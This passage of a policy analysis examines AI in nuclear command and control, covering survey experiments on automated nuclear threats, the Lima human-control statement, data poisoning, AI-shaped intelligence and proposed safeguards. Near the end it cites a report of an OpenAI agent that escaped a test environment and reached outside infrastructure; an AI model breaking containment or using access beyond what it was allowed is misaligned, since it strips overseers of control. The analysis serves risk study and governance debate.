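Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British respondents with a fictional crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said how strongly they would support British participation in the strikes.

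| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version, with softer wording | Each person read both versions, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | Higher | None (about 39% in both versions) |
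| Effect on support for the strikes | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Effect on the expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The softer wording in 2024 left out a sentence stating that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Without that sentence, automation still made the threat more believable to the public but no longer had a clear effect on their willingness to back down. Automation made MPs more willing to back down, but they did not find the threat more believable. Only the first survey, which had the strongest wording, found both effects.

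Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. The drop in MPs' support is also statistically borderline, because its p-value is about 0.02 and a strict correction for testing three outcomes would require a value below about 0.017.

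A threat normally works because giving in is safer than resisting. In the first survey, automation raised respondents' estimates of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO attacked, but it also raised their estimates of the chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points even if NATO held back. On those averages, automation didn't make holding back any safer relative to attacking, yet opposition to the strikes grew. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of accidents might encourage a target to back down. That would make sense if backing down led Russia to switch the system off sooner. Otherwise, the respondents were probably reacting out of dread.

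The experiments also measured only how the target responded. A leader who automated would have to give up personal control, which Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge many would hate to do, and then convince the enemy that the machine was really on. In the survey, intelligence agencies confirmed that it was, but a real opponent might suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from the MPs' results that the incentives to automate are "somewhat limited", though they warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that states may still be tempted.

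The results therefore support a modest version of the claim that a state gives something up by renouncing automation, since an automated threat might give an aggressor some leverage in a crisis. Britain and France have no apparent use for such a threat, so they would lose almost nothing by promising not to make one. Russia, the aggressor in the scenario, would lose more, and its April 2026 statement is among the vaguest that any nuclear power has made. On this evidence, the promise would be most valuable coming from states like Russia, which have the most reason to avoid making a clear one.

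### What followed the 2024 statement

Scharre and Depp see "modest progress" towards agreement among nuclear-armed states on human control since early 2024, when they published an article arguing for it. They call China's agreement in Lima "a valuable first step" and add that much work remains. That description fits the public record, but it leaves open whether the Lima statement caused any later developments.

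The statement has given diplomats and experts a common text to work from. Several later texts refer to it or resemble it, including the UN resolution of December 2025 and, in Lonergan's reading, China's account of the September 2026 summit. A commentary from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing describes it as "a clear red line", and Jiang reports that several Track 2 groups are looking for ways to deepen and broaden it.

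It is hard to show that the 2024 Lima statement by the United States and China changed any government's position. The United States had already promised to keep humans in control in 2022, and China had told the UN before 2024 that powerful weapons systems should stay under human control. Pakistan endorsed the Seoul blueprint two months before Lima. The statement is more likely to have influenced India and Russia, which both made new statements in 2026. But the passages quoted by the Arms Control Association do not mention Lima, and Russia was reporting to a treaty conference at which other nuclear powers had already made the same promise.

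Worries about cybersecurity are a more obvious cause of the 2026 AI talks than the nuclear promise, and would probably have brought the two governments together without it. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) published just before the meeting explains why AI was on the agenda: new models had found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had warned of attacks on American banks. Officials had also held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the promise in Lima. The leaders had to launch a dialogue again two years later, which suggests that neither the Geneva meeting nor the promise had led to regular talks.

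Progress on nuclear weapons themselves is less evident. A November 2025 opinion article in Breaking Defense urged Trump and Xi to extend the agreement to other nuclear powers and to have officials work out implementation and verification. Neither leader has announced either step. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice. In September, Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear matters since New START expired.

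The Lima statement may still have made later agreements easier. Sullivan said at the time that it showed the two countries could manage risk responsibly while competing, The Edge Singapore reported. The Trump administration also inherited wording that Xi had already accepted. With only one such statement to study, nobody can tell how the 2026 talks would have gone without it.

The most practical result of those talks, a channel for reporting AI incidents, may also work poorly in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Freeman expects officials in Beijing to stay silent until the top leadership decides how to respond, which could take days.

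## The case that the commitment changes little, and what its critics would add

Most critics of the human-control commitment want governments to keep it. In July 2026 Kimball called it "necessary" but "clearly insufficient". A month later the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) called it "woefully insufficient", citing the association's own research. The critics object that the commitment covers the launch order, while AI is more likely to do damage in the many steps before it.

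### What AI can affect before the order

Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang made this argument in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), a brief published four days before the Lima statement. They worried about entangled systems, threats to second-strike forces and bad data, none of which requires a machine to launch anything.

The Pentagon is building a network to link sensors and commanders across its conventional forces, and plans to connect parts of it to NC3. The network's software is supposed to give commanders options for action. Early in a war, staff officers would normally check a list of conventional targets for anything the enemy's nuclear forces depend on. Software with poor code or incomplete data might omit that check and propose a strike on a command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear weapons. If the strike went ahead, the enemy would have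 to guess whether a nuclear attack was beginning, which is the danger Acton described. The attacker would have made no decision about nuclear use, so its promise would not apply.

Klare and Liang expect that, among second-strike forces, mobile missile launchers will become vulnerable before submarines do, because the sensors needed to find submarines are still immature. Swarms of cheap drones could help to find the launchers, which would add to the pressure Hruby and Miller described to launch on warning. Drones could also cause an accident. If a software fault sent one into a nuclear missile launcher during a crisis, the launcher's owner might mistake the crash for the start of an attack.

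Bad data could come from the simulations that developers must use in place of real attacks. A model may learn patterns that exist only in the simulations and mistake a conventional strike for the prelude to a nuclear one. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, a tactic specialists call data poisoning. Klare and Liang add that a state might take dangerous risks in a crisis because it wrongly believed it had already poisoned its rival's systems.

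Shanahan, in his 2025 article, described four indirect ways for AI to influence a nuclear decision:

- An error in one model spreads to others, or several models interact in ways that nobody predicted.
- AI in intelligence or conventional systems shapes what leaders believe, and the leaders do not know that AI was involved.
- Staff use language models for routine analysis, and the output ends up in nuclear planning without a label.
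- AI agents, which are programs that act across networks with little supervision, do something that their users never intended.

Shanahan considers automated launch "relatively easy to proscribe" by comparison. At least the second route already has a basis in practice. Scharre and Depp wrote in War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Those were conventional operations, but a nuclear crisis would probably draw on the same kind of analysis.

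By September 2026 Shanahan had added a risk he called "epistemic capture", which he considered more insidious than automation bias. It seems worse because AI shapes so much of what commanders believe that they may have little independent evidence to check the AI against.

### A nuclear launch that breaks no promise

An invented example shows how these problems could combine. Two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one fires a dozen conventional missiles at an airbase where the other keeps bombers. Satellites and radars both detect the missiles, which are real. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that AI could change how warning systems process and present such information. Suppose a new model does this work, and its developers trained it mostly on simulated surprise attacks. It rates the salvo as 94% likely to be the start of a nuclear strike.

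The duty officer looks for a second opinion and finds an intelligence summary that also indicates a nuclear attack. A language model wrote the summary, partly from the first model's rating, but neither fact appears in it. The officer confirms the warning. Planning software then offers the president three nuclear responses and recommends the middle one. With six minutes left, the president asks two questions and accepts the recommendation. Crews check the codes and launch.

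A human decided to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima statement requires. People carried out the decision through "positive human actions", as they should under US law. No system started a nuclear decision autonomously, so the state also followed the UN resolution on that point. The American promise also covers the actions that inform a decision, and a human was in the loop there too, because an officer reviewed the warning. A critic could argue that the officer had no real control, but whether that breaks the promise depends on what "control" means.

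The example is contrived, and a frightened staff could make the same mistake without any AI. In 1979 American officers cancelled a false alarm after checking the raw sensor data. In the example, the raw data would have confirmed that missiles were coming, and the officers would have had to judge what the enemy intended. AI makes that judgment harder by supplying a second source that isn't independent, and by narrowing the president's choices in advance.

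In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose estimating the probability of such chains of failure. They borrow the method from civil nuclear regulators, who map how one fault can lead to another and estimate the probability of each step. In 1986 the US regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest states could similarly agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below, for instance, one in 10 million per year.

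To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AI system reports one false attack a year. Automatic checks miss one in 1,000 of these reports, officers miss one in 100 of the remainder, and a leader orders a strike in response to one in 100 of those that get through. The risk of an accidental launch is then one in 10 million per year. If automation bias leads officers to miss half of the false reports that reach them, the risk rises to one in 200,000 per year, 50 times higher. Both cases satisfy the commitment, because it requires a human in the loop but sets no standard for how often that person must catch an error.

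Real figures would be very uncertain. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is weak at estimating human and organisational failures, and the example depends on such a failure. They also accept that countries might be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little the promise guarantees. They write that without a limit on the risk, promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

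### What "human control" means

In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a SIPRI paper from March 2025, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan point out that the Seoul "Blueprint for Action" does not define "human control and involvement". In a longer SIPRI report that October, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues found that states had not specified which actions count as critical to informing or executing a nuclear decision. The meaning of NC3 also varies by country. In China it refers mainly to the software used in command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. Two governments could therefore sign the same text and commit themselves to different things.

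Governments have argued about human control of conventional autonomous weapons since 2014 without settling the matter. According to the October report, Britain says the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, while Russia objects to discussing degrees at all. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a looser standard than its promise of a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. This matters for nuclear risk because conventional systems can feed information to nuclear ones or attack an enemy's nuclear forces.

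Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, offers a minimum definition in the network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). Under it, decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. By that standard, the launch in the example would have broken the promise, because the officer did not know where the summary came from.

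The requirement for time may be the hardest to meet. The SIPRI report cites an adviser to the prime minister of Pakistan, which has endorsed the Seoul text. He or she said that during the May 2025 conflict with India, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Probably no one could challenge a model's assumptions in that time.

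Some governments without nuclear weapons have a different objection to the promise. They fear that a rule about how humans should decide on nuclear use makes such use look legitimate. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, cites confidential US government sources who said Washington dropped the nuclear clause from its 2023 Political Declaration because of this concern. Su and colleagues report that officials from countries without nuclear weapons expressed the same worry in closed meetings. A more detailed definition could strengthen the objection, because it would spell out the proper way to order a nuclear strike.

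### Why the promise is hard to verify

Inspectors have mostly checked compliance with nuclear agreements by looking for physical evidence. In their March paper, Su and colleagues explain that this approach works poorly for AI. An inspector can count missile silos, but software leaves much less physical evidence, and a state could remove a model before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards.

Audits of training data would also have to stay inside each country, because the NPT restricts what nuclear-weapon states can share. The paper suggests a possible exception for a few close allies, such as Britain and the United States, which have had a nuclear cooperation agreement since 1958. It also cites the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in which 30 countries, with and without nuclear weapons, study how to build confidence in compliance when states cannot share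 everything. That experience might help with AI, but nobody has yet shown how an outsider could confirm that a human controls a nuclear decision.

The lack of verification is a weaker objection to the promise than it seems, because most leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Rivals can therefore put some trust in the promise without inspections. They have less reason to trust a promise to give up something useful, such as faster warning, so verification is a bigger problem for several of the measures that critics want to add.

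### What the critics would add

The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are working on a more systematic list of measures. Proposals so far come from separate papers and speeches, and the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page, which describes the joint project, calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to draw up specific policies, test them for the United States in tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there.

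Klare and Liang want a person to carry information from the early-warning system to the separate system that authorises a launch. They would also keep unnecessary new software out of the American NC3 modernisation and require autonomous weapons to shut down if they lose radio contact with their operators. Kimball wants AI used in warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and would bar AI from selecting nuclear targets. Shanahan wants US national security leaders, at a minimum, to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear planning.

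The proposed moratorium comes from a 2023 report that Saltini wrote for the ELN, which does not take institutional positions. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states would stop adding high-risk AI models to NC3 until they agreed on a way to assess the risks. Official talks about human control would cover lower-risk models. In the 2025 brief, Saltini proposes judging an application by the model's technical weaknesses, its place in or near NC3, and the human checks and backups around it, and argues that an AI failure should never be able to cause a catastrophe.

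A fail-safe review examines whether a country's safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use work. Su and colleagues want any review like the one the United States conducted in 2022 to cover AI model failures. Gryazin wants states to repeat such reviews as the technology changes. He mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and gained access to outside infrastructure. He writes that the incident shows why assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though it does not show that AI could break into nuclear command.

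Several of these ideas appear in the Rome Declaration of July 2026, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 200 people attended the assembly, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The declaration calls for fail-safe reviews, longer decision times, a move away from launch-on-warning, and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. It does not define "reckless", so negotiators would face the same problem as with "human control".

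The proposals say little about cost, so the last column of this comparison is mostly inference.

| Measure | What it could prevent | Who could check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating warning from launch authority | A false warning that triggers a launch without human action | The state's own engineers | A slower response |
| No AI in nuclear target selection | Software that shapes the leader's choices | The state's own planners | Fewer new options during a war |
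| Disclosure of AI-generated assessments | Leaders who mistake AI output for independent analysis | The state's own officials | Record-keeping and some delay |
| Moratorium on high-risk models in NC3 | Errors by unreliable or opaque models inside nuclear command | Nobody outside the state at present | Lost speed, and fear that rivals are cheating |
| Fail-safe reviews | Weaknesses that stay hidden until a crisis | Independent reviewers with security clearance | Staff time, and a list of weaknesses to keep secret |
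| Audits of data and models | Poisoned or unsuitable training data | National auditors, perhaps with a close ally | Wider access to secret systems |
| Reports to an international expert body | Exaggerated fears about a rival's use of AI | Experts could question the reports but not confirm them | Some loss of secrecy |
| An end to prompt-launch postures | A decision within minutes on an unconfirmed warning | Inspectors, for physical steps such as removing warheads | Possible loss of land-based missiles in a first strike |

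Separating warning from launch authority would not have prevented the launch in the example, because people had already passed the warning along at every stage. The moratorium might have kept the warning model out, but it would not have covered the language model that wrote the intelligence summary if that model was outside NC3. A review or audit might have found the flaw in the training data. With disclosure, the officer would have known that AI had written the summary, but would also have needed to know that the summary drew on the warning model's rating.

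Giving up launch-on-warning would have helped most. The president could have waited for the missiles to land, and it would then have been clear that they were conventional. But this is the measure nuclear-armed states seem least likely to accept. They keep prompt-launch options partly because they fear losing land-based missiles in a first strike, and Su and colleagues think states are holding to these postures more firmly than before.

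### Whether asking for more would achieve less

The critics' longer list of demands may produce no agreement at all. China took a year to accept one sentence about human control. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against a UN resolution that called for human oversight of the whole command system. Pressing governments to define their terms could also backfire, because a state comfortable with a vague promise may prefer no promise to a precise one.

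Su and colleagues accept part of this. They expect blanket bans on AI capabilities to fail because states want the military advantage, and recommend a "concrete and easily achievable goal" for the near term. One of their suggestions is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, since apparently no state operates one. Even that might be difficult, because Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

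Critics answer that the promise can itself do harm if governments treat it as a solution. Saltini and Pan warn that it creates a "false sense of security". The lack of follow-up gives this some support. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*, an event page from September 2026, notes that there were still no talks on how to apply or enforce the principle. But bad relations between governments would explain this at least as well as complacency.

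Gryazin's more practical answer is that treaty negotiations will take time, but governments can meanwhile test their hotlines, exchange national principles on human control and give notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Many of the other measures need no foreign partner. For example, the United States could label AI-generated intelligence, keep warning systems separate from launch authority and repeat its fail-safe review without putting the existing promise at risk. The worry about overreaching applies mainly to the moratorium and to ending prompt launch, because those would require a state to give up a capability that its rivals might secretly keep.
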